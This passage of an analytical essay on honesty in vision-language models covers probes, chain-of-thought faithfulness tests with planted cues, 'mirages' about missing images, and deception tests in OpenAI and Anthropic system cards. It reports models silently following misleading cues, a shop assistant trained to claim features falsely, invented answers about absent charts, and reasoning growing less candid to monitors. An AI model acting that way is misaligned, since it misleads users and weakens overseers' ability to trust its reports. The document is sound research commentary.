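The largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but it is not evidence of what LLaVA had registered, because a technical problem prevented the researchers from extracting that model's attention. They used Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead, both for LLaVA and for the two InternVL models. The four models tested with highlighting based on their own attention still gained 5.5 points on average.

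These four models had therefore located evidence that they failed to use properly, but they had not necessarily read it. Someone can look at the right line of a receipt and misread the total, and covering the other lines may help them read it correctly the second time. Zhou and colleagues' probes are better evidence on this point because they recovered the count itself, not just its location.

### Signs of an unused image

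If a model's activations showed when it was answering without using the image, developers could catch such answers even when they were correct. *Mirage Probes* describes an attempt to find such a signal. It uses the proxy described earlier, comparing a model's answers with and without the image. The researchers labelled the answer to the real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then looked for rewordings of the same question about the same image that received different labels, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing the topic.

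Linear probes on the activations from runs with the image predicted the label with 72% accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored 65% and 52%, so the activations contained a little information about the label that the wording didn't.

Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better, at 92% and 77%. However, the label depends on how the model behaved without the image, so activations from that run may be enough to predict the label.

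The paper hypothesizes that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. The evidence is that the probes worked better on a set of radiology questions whose text gave few clues than on questions whose text gave many. Testing the hypothesis would require interventions such as state swaps.

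### Used but not mentioned

A model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue, because they then know what the reasoning ought to mention. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of coloured polygons and asked multiple-choice questions about the colours. They selected 50 pictures for which the model had answered correctly and added marks endorsing a wrong option. The model then chose that option for 44 of the pictures, and in 40 of those 44 cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. In one example, it described a purple polygon as red, as if it were only reporting what it saw.

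The researchers then added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong option. The model now followed the cues in 49 of the 50 cases, but there were only 6 in which its reasoning mentioned no cue. A test that counts unmentioned influences would show a large improvement, even though the model was wrong more often than before. Most of the improvement came from mentioning the written hint, and in 41 of the 49 wrong answers the reasoning still left out the marks in the image. According to Rahimiakbar and colleagues, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) had also found that models mention subtle cues in images less often than explicit ones in text.

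Asking for better explanations didn't reliably produce better answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to describe its evidence first and acknowledge any cues. On 40 of the polygon pictures, this removed all 6 silent errors, but the model still chose the wrong option 39 times. On photographs with recoloured objects, the share of wrong answers that followed the cues rose from 83% to 95%.

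Planted cues are artificial, and a model might report ordinary visual evidence more faithfully. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, used an image editor to remove one object from each of several thousand photographs. They checked whether eight open models changed their answers and whether the explanations mentioned the object. When removing the object changed the answer, the step-by-step reasoning had mentioned it in only 34–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

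Those figures probably make the reasoning look worse than it was. As a control, the researchers passed 500 photographs through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. With step-by-step reasoning, one model changed its answer for 8.0% of these, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed an object. Many of the changed answers may therefore have had nothing to do with the object, and leaving an irrelevant object out of the reasoning is not a flaw.

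Menzat and colleagues also compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written after it. For all eight models, the later explanations more closely tracked the objects that mattered. This may seem surprising, since only reasoning that comes first can influence the answer. Part of the difference may again be noise. When the model answered first, the control edits changed only 3.6% of its answers, so there were fewer accidental changes that the explanations could fail to reflect.

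### Mentioned but not used

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by citing a visual detail on which its answer didn't depend, as when a model described the rhea's "two legs" but had taken the number from the species. Menzat and colleagues' results contain many possible examples. Qwen3.5-9B's step-by-step reasoning mentioned the removed object in 929 of 2,841 multiple-choice cases, and in 720 of those the answer stayed the same without the object. Most of these 720 may not be failures. If a photograph shows a chef's hat, a stove and a frying pan, a model can cite the pan as evidence that someone is cooking and still give the same answer when the pan is gone.

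In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models that appear to look again at a picture while they reason. The model writes down the coordinates of a region, and a tool adds an enlarged crop of that region to the input for the next step. When the researchers replaced the crops with ones from the wrong part of the picture but kept the written reasoning, accuracy barely changed on a benchmark that requires finding small details in large pictures. It changed considerably when they instead kept the crops and put mistakes into the written reasoning. They attribute this to the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything relevant.

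The experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the models largely ignore the crops. The written reasoning that follows a crop may already state what the crop showed. If it contains the words "the scarf is red", the model can answer from those words, and swapping the crop afterwards will have no effect even though the information came from the crop. The original image also remains in the input. A stricter test would replace the crop and then have the model rewrite the reasoning that follows it.

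The strong effect of changes to the text is open to question too. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs with misleading cues and replaced the start of its response with various texts:

| Text supplied to the model | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning, written with the misleading cues present | 3 |
| Reasoning it had written for the same photograph without the cues | 30 |
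| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| Reasoning written without the cues, with the answer taken out | 1 |

A bare answer helped more than full reasoning that led to an answer. When editing a model's reasoning changes its conclusion, this may simply be because the edit suggested a different answer. The last row is less conclusive than it looks because the text left after the researchers removed the answer was mostly generic.

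Liu, Pan and colleagues also introduced two scores for the crops, both assigned by GPT-4o. One records whether the crops support the model's answer, and the other whether someone could answer the question correctly from the crops alone. The crops often failed on both counts. The scores help judge whether a user could check an answer against the crops, but they don't measure whether the crops influenced the answer, since even a perfectly chosen crop might have played no part in it.

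*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether an answer depends on the visual cues cited in the reasoning for it. A model marks those cues and then proposes an edit to them that makes the original answer wrong, producing an original and edited pair. If the answer really depended on those cues, it should change when they do.

### Larger and newer models

Probes and state swaps require access to a model's activations, so most of this evidence comes from small open models. Errors became rarer with size in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, where the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL favoured the visible colour for 75% of pictures and the 72-billion version for 96%. The larger model still favoured the usual colour for 39 pictures, but its states distinguished the two colours at least as strongly for these as for the rest, so it had still registered the visible colour.

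The same may not hold for the leading commercial models. They still give the usual number for many edited pictures, but outsiders can't determine at which stage the detail is lost. Many of them also reason at length before they answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues' model had to give a number immediately. Reasoning gives a model more chances to attend to the image positions again, but also more chances to reason its way to the usual number.

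Tests of written explanations don't need access to activations, so Rahimiakbar and colleagues could run small ones on recent commercial models. The results depended heavily on the task. On questions that compare pictures by style or similarity, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 cases and mentioned them in 15 of those 19. On the photographs with recoloured objects, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 0 of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tested only on the polygons, followed the cues in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that unmentioned influences aren't confined to old or open models.

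### "It knew but did not say"

Researchers often describe these results in terms that suggest an internal conflict, such as "seeing but not believing". *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites a similar phrase, "seeing but lying", from work on models that score well on perception but whose stated reasoning is unfaithful. For the three-legged ostrich, "it knew but did not say" is an overstatement. In about half of the failures, a probe could read the count from a state that had little effect on the answer. Similarly, a person's eyes may take in every letter of a misspelt word without the person noticing the mistake, and we wouldn't say that they knew about it.

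"Knew" would fit better if the model could also use the count for other things, such as answering the follow-up questions suggested earlier alongside Harding's criteria. Zhou and colleagues' second wording was a small step in this direction, and the model failed in the same way. It would be even stronger evidence if the model counted three legs in its reasoning and then answered "two" without explanation.

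"Did not say" also suggests that the model held something back. The components that override visible colours with usual ones come closest to doing this, since disabling them often led the model to give the visible colour. But giving too much weight to a prior is an error of judgement and needn't involve concealment. Someone who glimpses a third leg, dismisses it as a shadow and answers "two" has also registered the leg, but isn't hiding it.

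With the planted marks, by contrast, "did not say" is literally true, because the marks changed the model's answer and the model left them out of its reasoning. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether the model could identify the marks, so we don't know whether it knew about them. A researcher could find out by showing the model the same picture and asking whether anything in it endorses one of the options. If the model described the marks, it could have mentioned them in its reasoning too, though it might still have been unable to tell that they had changed its answer.

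## Which kind of grounding does honesty about images require?

Comparing what a model says with what the image shows isn't enough to test honesty, because an honest model can be wrong about a picture, and a model that describes a picture correctly can still give a false account of how it knows. A test could instead examine whether the image caused the statement, how much a listener can learn about the image from the statement, or whether the statement matches what the model represents.

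### Truth, accuracy, calibration and honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, separates accuracy from honesty. A model is accurate if its belief is true and honest if it states what it believes. A model that miscounts the legs of the three-legged ostrich and reports its count is honest but inaccurate. If it correctly believes there are three legs but says there are two, its belief is accurate but its statement is dishonest. A dishonest statement can also be true, as when a model wrongly believes that an ordinary ostrich has three legs but says it has two.

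In that benchmark, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, gave GPT-5 the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, though, the two scores were weakly positively correlated.

Some definitions of honesty require both sincerity and accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as models' capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". A model that misreads a picture can't do both, so under this definition every sincere mistake is a failure of honesty. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) separates honesty from accuracy and warns that factual correctness alone can't establish honesty.

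Calibration doesn't require a model to check the image for what it reports. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Suppose one bird in a thousand in a test has three legs, and whenever a model recognizes a bird, it answers "two" and gives that answer a probability of 99.9%. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though it never uses the part of the image that shows the legs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) adds that calibration is a property of a probability distribution the user never sees.

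### Two claims in one sentence

Anyone who says "The scan shows a fracture" claims both that there is a fracture and that the scan is their ground for saying so. If a model guesses "fracture" from the wording of the question, and the patient does have one, the first claim is true and the second is false.

The second claim is easy to overlook in English because, as Asudeh and Toivonen (2017) explain, speakers can express the source of their information but don't have to. Other languages require it, including Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil. In an example that AnderBois reproduces, a Tariana speaker who says that José has played football must choose a verb ending that shows whether they saw it, heard it, inferred it, assumed it or were told. Linguists call such markers evidentials.

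Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, stresses that evidentials mark the source of a statement and have no direct connection with whether it is true. A speaker can therefore lie by choosing the wrong evidential. In Tariana, a person who counted the ostrich's legs would use the visual form. The assumed form, which marks conclusions from reasoning or common sense, would suit someone who noticed only that it was an ostrich and inferred the number of legs. If that person used the visual form, they would mislead their listeners even if the bird had two legs.

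*Seeing and knowing* argues that some "direct" evidentials mark the speaker's authority over a topic, based on their involvement in it rather than on what they perceived. "The scan shows" can work this way in English too, since it sounds more authoritative than "there is probably a fracture".

Claims about source can also be harder to dispute. Murray (2010), who studied Cheyenne, argues that listeners can't directly challenge or deny the content added by evidentials, which mark how a speaker knows something. In English, "the scan shows a fracture" states the source in the main verb, so a listener can reply "no, it doesn't". A model that answers only "fracture" or "two" states no source to dispute.

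### When nobody mentions the source

A bare "two" can still imply where the number came from. Philosophers have debated a similar case devised by Jennifer Lackey, which *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) discusses at length. Test results for a patient of Matilda, a cancer specialist, arrive on her day off. A competent student reviews them and tells her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Relying entirely on the student, Matilda tells the patient, "you have pancreatic cancer." Lackey grants that Matilda knows the diagnosis, which is correct, but holds that a specialist shouldn't flatly assert a diagnosis when she can't explain the evidence for it.

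Bird and Hills disagree, arguing that a family doctor who passes on a laboratory's finding of anaemia does nothing wrong, and that medicine couldn't function if specialists had to re-examine everything. They do accept that an expert sometimes has to use their own expertise. When a committee invites an engineer to explain a disaster, the invitation implies that the engineer will answer from expertise, and the committee may rightly feel cheated if the answer is only hearsay.

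That seems the right way to think about pictures. Someone who attaches a photograph and asks how many legs this animal has is inviting the model to look, so the answer "two" implies that it looked. The same answer doesn't imply this if the question is how many legs ostriches have and the photograph is only decoration.

Many philosophers think that people should assert only what they know, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* counts this among the field's most prominent proposals. Turri, in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, argues that the evidence supports it. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that assertion needs no special norm, because whatever makes other actions wrong can also explain why some assertions are wrong. We don't have to settle this. Anyone who recognizes an ordinary ostrich normally knows that it has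 two legs, so they could say "two" without breaking the knowledge norm. They would break it if they said "I counted two" without having counted, because nobody can know something false.

### Bullshit

A false claim about one's source needn't be a lie. Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, gave the best-known account of speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to lead others away from it. Someone who lies about how much money is in his pocket misrepresents both the amount and his belief about it. A bullshitter hides that he isn't trying to report the facts. He doesn't care whether what he says is true, and it may well be. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and still be wrong because of "how it was made".

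In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal has just had her tonsils out and tells Ludwig Wittgenstein that she feels like a dog that has been run over. He answers in disgust that she doesn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal isn't lying, because she does feel bad. But as Frankfurt reads Wittgenstein's reaction, her description is more specific than anything she has to go on. Qwen3.8-27B's description of how the rhea was holding its two legs has the same fault, because recognizing a bird couldn't support that much detail.

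It isn't obvious that software can be indifferent to anything. Some philosophers say that language models are indifferent to truth because they have no attitudes at all. Fisher (2024) points out that if models have no attitudes, they have no intentions either. It is then doubtful that they say anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees, and something that says nothing can't bullshit. Fisher therefore defines bullshitting without mentioning mental states. A system bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a statement that it hasn't first assessed for truth.

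On this definition, models can bullshit, but they don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher got ChatGPT to describe how the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond and came out smiling. In November, ChatGPT replied to the same prompt that there was no record of any such incident. Mirages also fit the definition, and a model asked about a missing image could likewise tell the user that there is no image.

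Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. For each of many statements they estimated the model's belief p, the probability it gave to the statement being true, and recorded whether it claimed the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. If the claims follow the beliefs closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the model systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, r is near −1 and the index is again near 0, since a liar isn't indifferent. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

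Liang and colleagues applied the index to a small Llama model acting as an assistant in a simulated shop, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying customers. When the assistant had information that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed that the product had it 12% of the time, and the retrained model 68%. When the assistant had no information either way, such claims rose from 21% to 85%. The index rose by about 0.29. They conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

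The "belief" in the index is the probability of the first token of the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, so the index compares one output with another. The index also takes the beliefs as given. Suppose a model ignores images, gives "this ostrich has two legs" a high probability and "this ostrich has three legs" a low one, and makes claims that match those probabilities. Its index is close to 0 even if it adds "as the photograph shows" every time.

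### Six models and one ostrich

Suppose a user shows the edited photograph to six models and asks, "How many legs does this ostrich have?" Because the question names the species, a model could answer "two" without using the image. Five models reply, "I can see two legs." The sixth replies, "I can see three legs, but grass hides the feet, so I can't tell how many toes it has."

| What the model does | Is the number true? | Grounding in the legs | Honest about the number? | Honest about the source? |
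|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | No | None | Yes | No |
| Recognizes the bird and answers from its prior | No | None, though the image did supply the species | Yes | No |
| Registers the third leg but answers from its prior | No | Inner information about the legs, which the answer doesn't reflect | Probably | No |
| Misperceives the legs and reports sincerely | No | Causal and representational, but the state is wrong | Yes | Yes |
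| Represents three legs but says two because training rewarded that answer | No | A correct state, which the answer doesn't express | No | No |
| Sees, uses and reports the third leg | Yes | Causal, informational and representational | Yes | Yes |

The first five models give the same false answer in the same words, yet one of them is entirely honest and one is lying about the number. The model that recognizes the bird could also have been honest by replying, "It's an ostrich, so it presumably has two legs." That reply would be just as false and come from the same process, but it wouldn't misrepresent anything.

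The third row is the most debatable. If the registered leg has no effect on anything the model does, it is hard to say that the model takes the leg to be there, and "two" is then an honest mistake. A stricter standard would blame the model for not attending to its own evidence. Anthropic's description of the character it intends for its Claude models, parts of which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, leans toward the stricter standard. It counts tracking the truth and refusing to deceive oneself as part of honesty.

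The verdicts on source also need defending, because a model may have no information about where its answer came from. People are often wrong about what led them to a belief, and we don't call them liars for it. But we would object to someone who said "I saw it myself" about everything, whether or not they had. That suggests a test for models. If a researcher covers the legs in the image and the model changes "I can see two" to "it presumably has two", its wording depends on the source of its answer. If the wording stays the same, "I can see" is bullshit in Fisher's sense, even when the model did use the image.

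When the photograph is the ordinary one instead of the edited one, all six models can correctly answer "two". Even the rewarded model says what it represents, so comparing its statement with its belief would reveal nothing wrong. But it is honest about the number only by luck, because it would also have said "two" about three legs, and a test that uses only ordinary pictures will miss this.

### Testing for causes

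The best argument for requiring causal grounding is that "I can see" implies it. Users rely on that implication and usually can't check it. Someone who gets a second opinion on an X-ray wants another look at the X-ray, and they haven't had one if the answer came from the wording of the question, even if the answer is right. A researcher can detect this in true answers as well as false ones by editing the picture and checking how the answer changes, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. The researcher has to decide which differences in the picture the answer should respond to, but doesn't need a fuller account of what the answer must be based on, or a view about whether models have beliefs.

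A model that sincerely misperceives an image passes this test, and it should, because the test is for honesty. Suppose the model mistakes the third leg for a shadow and answers "two". If someone edits out one of the other legs, its answer drops to "one", so the answer depends on the legs even though it is wrong about them. Passing such a model would be a serious flaw in a test of accuracy.

Such models probably exist. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined cases in which models said that an object had a colour or material it didn't have. It measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" with the real image and with a blank grey one. The real-image measurement explained the false answers better, but partly because those answers came from the run with the real image. The blank-image measurement is more informative. It predicted errors about colour but not material, so at least the material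 errors seem to have come from what the models took from the picture.

A harder problem for the causal target is that a liar can also meet it. Suppose training rewards a model for always reporting one leg fewer than it sees, so it answers "two" for three legs, "three" for four and "four" for five. Its answers depend on the legs at every step and rise with their number. We could fail this model by requiring the right answer for every picture, but then the sincere misperceiver would fail as well. We can therefore use causal tests to check whether a model looked, but not whether it reported what it saw.

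### Measuring information

Informational grounding has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it without examining a model's internals. They need only a set of pictures with known answers and a record of what the model said, so they can measure it for thousands of models and questions.

There is also a principled argument for it. People ask questions to learn things, and what goes on in the speaker may not matter to them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the view that a model's outputs are "quasi-assertions", which lack the beliefs and intentions behind a human assertion but, when all goes well, transmit information in fundamentally the same way. On this view, the speaker's attitudes might make no difference to how the listener gains knowledge, and a test of what models transmit would measure everything a listener needs.

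However, the measure doesn't distinguish lies from honest statements. The model that always reports one leg fewer scores as well as an honest one, as did the model that was always wrong about dogs. Actual users don't know that it does this, so they take "two" to mean two. We might repair the measure by requiring the listener to interpret words only in their normal sense, but it would then measure accuracy, because it would score statements by whether they fit the picture.

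The score also can't recognize honest mistakes. The five models that answer "two" to both ostriches give answers that don't indicate which one they saw, so a model that sincerely misperceives an image gets the same score as one that lies. A low score is still a useful warning because it identifies questions on which a model claims to see something but its answers carry no information about it, though someone then has to find out why.

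### Comparing the statement with what the model represents

The sincere misperceiver and the rewarded model both say "two" about three legs, but the misperceiver represents two legs and the rewarded model represents three. Only the representational target separates them by this difference. If honesty means not misrepresenting what one takes to be so, it seems a test must find out what the model takes to be so. This comparison also matters most for safety, because better vision would correct the misperceiver's answer but not the rewarded model's.

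The difficulty is finding the representation. As the disjunction problem showed, a state that we read as "two legs" might mean only "bird", and deciding which it means requires a theory of content. Representing something also isn't enough for believing it, since a person can picture a three-legged ostrich without thinking that there is one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that minds contain many representations that aren't beliefs, and that beliefs differ from these in having truth as their standard of correctness.

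*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a leg count, these would require roughly that the state is usually right, fits with related states (such as one for "an odd number of legs"), works the same way for dogs and insects, and guides what the model does. The model that registers the third leg but never uses it fails the use criterion. The rewarded model could meet all four if it relied on "three" whenever the question wasn't directly about the number of legs.

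That last possibility offers a way to test for belief from the outside. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether one hidden quantity, inferred from some of a model's answers and interpreted as its degree of belief, can predict its responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were good enough that Smolin and Wilder consider talk of beliefs useful. A researcher could use follow-up questions like those discussed with Harding's criteria, and ask the model which of two bets on the number of legs it would take. If every answer fits three legs except the answer to "How many legs does it have?", that is good evidence of dishonesty, but not proof, because training may have affected the answers to some phrasings more than others without producing any single belief behind them.

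Even a perfect reading of the model's beliefs would not show where those beliefs came from. The model that recognizes the bird believes that the bird has two legs and says so. Its statement passes the comparison because it matches the belief, even though the model is claiming to have seen what it only assumed.

### Combining them

A visual report makes one claim about the scene and another about the source, so it makes sense to test them separately, using the representational comparison for the first and a causal comparison for the second. Together, the two comparisons classify all six models correctly.

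Requiring both isn't quite enough, because a model could pass the two tests for unrelated reasons. If the photograph has the caption "three-legged ostrich", a model might represent the three legs correctly but take its answer, "I can see three legs", from the caption. The answer would then match what the model represents without being caused by it. The answer has to come from the state that the legs produced, which a researcher could test by changing that state and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

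The combined target is also more lenient in one respect than a demand for grounding. Honesty requires only that a statement have the grounding it claims or implies, so not everything a model says about a picture has to come from the picture. "It's an ostrich, so it presumably has two legs" is honest even though it isn't causally grounded in the legs. A test that penalized every answer from the prior would also penalize answers that the model admitted were guesses.

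The same applies to certainty. The last of the six models said it couldn't make out the feet. If it had stated the number of toes as confidently as the number of legs, it would have implied that it saw both equally well. A researcher could blur the feet gradually and check whether the model's wording becomes more cautious.

The drawback is that both halves are hard to test. The causal half requires carefully edited pictures, and the representational half requires either access to activations or many indirect questions. The result is also only as reliable as the argument for calling some state of the model a belief. If that argument is weak, it would be better to report the two results separately than to combine them into one honesty score.

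### If models believe nothing

A sceptic would say that the representational half measures nothing, because models have no beliefs to be honest about. On this view, the rewarded model is a machine that gives misleading output without lying, like a petrol pump someone has adjusted to overstate what it delivers.

One response is to look for someone else whose honesty is at stake, since a chatbot may make assertions on another person's behalf, as a messenger can. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds this unconvincing for general-purpose chatbots because it is often unclear whom they speak for. For example, a chatbot's developers have no opinion about this particular ostrich's legs.

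Another response keeps the standard but drops the requirement that the speaker believe what it says. Engineers faced this problem when they designed FIPA-ACL, a language for messages between computer programs. According to *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a program could properly use the message "inform" only if it believed the content. Nobody could verify a program's beliefs from the outside, so other researchers redefined the messages in terms of public commitments. On that approach, "I can see two legs" commits whoever is responsible for the model to the claims that there are two legs in the picture and that the model used them, both of which can be checked.

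This change barely affects the claim about the source, because whether the legs affected the answer is a fact about the system even if the system has no mind. It weakens the distinction between the sincere misperceiver and the rewarded model more, since both break the same commitment about the number. But the distinction is still useful, even to a sceptic, because the two faults need different fixes.

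## Do current honesty tests tell the kinds of grounding apart?

Current honesty tests mostly don't tell the kinds of grounding apart. The tests that developers present as measuring honesty or deception about images mainly check whether a model declines to answer when there is nothing to see. Older hallucination benchmarks check whether its answers are right. A model that looks at the three-legged ostrich, sees two legs and sincerely reports two can get the same results on these tests as one that never looked at the legs but claims to have counted them.

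### Charts that aren't there

OpenAI tests for deception by asking models questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives deception rates of 87% for the older model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it partly or wholly impossible tasks, including questions about images that weren't supplied, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The 9% therefore mainly shows how well this training generalized to chart questions. It may not generalize to other pictures. GPT-5 also produced mirages on Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues' set of questions about missing images.

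Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much worse results for GPT-5.2. OpenAI now divided the prompts by how strictly they prescribed the form of the answer:

| Prompts about missing charts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54.0% |

GPT-5's 9% isn't comparable with these figures because the scoring seems to have changed. In August, OpenAI reported the share of responses "classified as deceptive", but in December it measured whether the model attempted an answer.

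OpenAI attributes the rise partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which forced GPT-5.2 to choose between following the instruction and declining to answer. The figures partly support this, since strict requirements raised GPT-5.1's rate by only 0.2 points but GPT-5.2's by 34.8. However, GPT-5.2's rate was also about 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's on the lenient prompts, where format should matter much less. If the strict prompts were equally affected by that change, it explains about 20 points of their 54.5-point rise, and the format explains the other 35 or so. This estimate is rough because the two sets of prompts may contain different questions.

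### Is an attempted answer deceptive?

OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Whether a number given for a missing chart fits this definition depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model is asked "How many lines does the plot show? Only output an integer" with no plot attached, and it answers "4". If the model noted in its reasoning that there was no plot and then chose a likely number, the answer is deceptive because it misrepresents that reasoning. But if the model described a plot with four lines in its reasoning, the answer matches that reasoning. The answer is then a mirage, which is a serious failure, but it isn't deception under OpenAI's definition unless the implied claim to have looked at a plot counts as misrepresenting an action.

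With a lenient prompt, the model could also reply, "There's no plot attached, but plots like this often show about four lines." This reply doesn't misrepresent anything, but it is arguably an attempt to answer. A count of attempts can therefore include concealed guesses, mirages and admitted guesses without distinguishing between them.

OpenAI makes a finer distinction in the same system card when it discusses some coding tests in which the task didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was given. The model tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI called this arguably benign because the model had made a "good faith attempt" and hadn't falsely claimed success. By the same reasoning, guessing about a missing chart would be arguably benign if the model admitted it was guessing.

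I don't think it would clear the bare integer.

If a user asks for the number of lines in a missing plot as an integer, an honest reply breaks the format, but an invented number is worse for the user than none. If a program is collecting the answers, "4" goes into the spreadsheet unnoticed, whereas a sentence about the missing plot at least causes an error. Still, a model that gives too much weight to formatting instructions has a different fault from one that hides what it has detected, and it needs different training.

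OpenAI could apply its definition more directly, because it can read the model's full reasoning. It already does this for real conversations, using monitors that flag problems such as answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. By this measure, deception fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, while the missing-chart rates rose. Running the same monitors on the missing-chart responses would separate concealed guesses from mirages, provided the reasoning is candid. Models' reasoning may be becoming less candid, however. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains.

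### What replaced the missing charts

The missing-chart test isn't among the deception tests in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead estimate how often each model would deceive people in typical ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. The estimates for GPT-5.5 suggested a rise in invented facts, although OpenAI suspects its method of removing personal details caused false alarms. Missing images are presumably rare in such conversations, so a model could get much worse at handling them without noticeably changing these estimates.

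OpenAI reports two main tests of whether Astra deceives users, one on coding and one in which the model needs a search tool that isn't available. The card's section on image inputs covers only whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests.

The search test has a better scoring rule than the missing-chart test. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search, so an admitted guess passes. The rule would work equally well for charts, where a response would fail if it didn't mention that the chart was missing. On the search test at maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about ten times as often as Astra.

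### Absent attachments

Anthropic tests similar behaviour but calls it "input hallucination", which covers anything a model invents about its own situation, such as a tool or a file. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes 500 prompts with missing context. Some contain an unfilled placeholder, and others refer to an attachment that isn't there or a conversation that never took place. Anthropic expects an honest model to point out what is missing and ask for it.

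Anthropic doesn't say how many, if any, of the missing attachments were images, so the test gives no hallucination rate for images. Mythos Preview had the lowest overall rate of the models compared, but Anthropic published the rates only in a chart. Anthropic also selected prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate, which inflates Opus 4.6's rate and makes the other models look better by comparison.

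Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no separate section on missing context. It reports that, in an automated audit, the new model was less likely than previous ones to hallucinate inputs. One model puts the tested model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of scenarios. The audit is evidence of improvement, but we can't use it to estimate how often the model describes images that aren't there.

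The April card also describes a false-premise test whose design would suit missing images better. Anthropic asks the model about something made up, both directly ("Does X exist?") and as if it were real ("How is X typically applied?"). The model counts as dishonest if it says X doesn't exist when asked directly but answers as if X exists when the user assumes it does.

For images, a researcher could, without attaching a chart, ask "Is there a chart attached?" in one conversation and "How many lines does the chart show?" in another. If the model answers "yes" and "four", it is apparently mistaken about its input. If it answers "no" and "four", it could detect that the chart was missing but described it anyway. A count of attempted answers misses this difference, but anyone with access to the model can test for it. The second pattern doesn't prove dishonesty, because the direct question may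 prompt a check that the other question doesn't.

### Questions without answers

*MoHoBench* (2025) keeps the image and makes the question unanswerable. It assesses honesty by how models respond to more than 12,000 such questions, which fall into four types. For the photograph of the ostrich, examples might be:

- a question that depends on context outside the picture, such as "What did this ostrich eat yesterday?"
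- a question with a false premise, such as "What colour is the ostrich's saddle?"
- a subjective or philosophical question, such as "Does this ostrich have a meaningful life?"
- a question that is too vague, such as "What is that thing next to the other one?"

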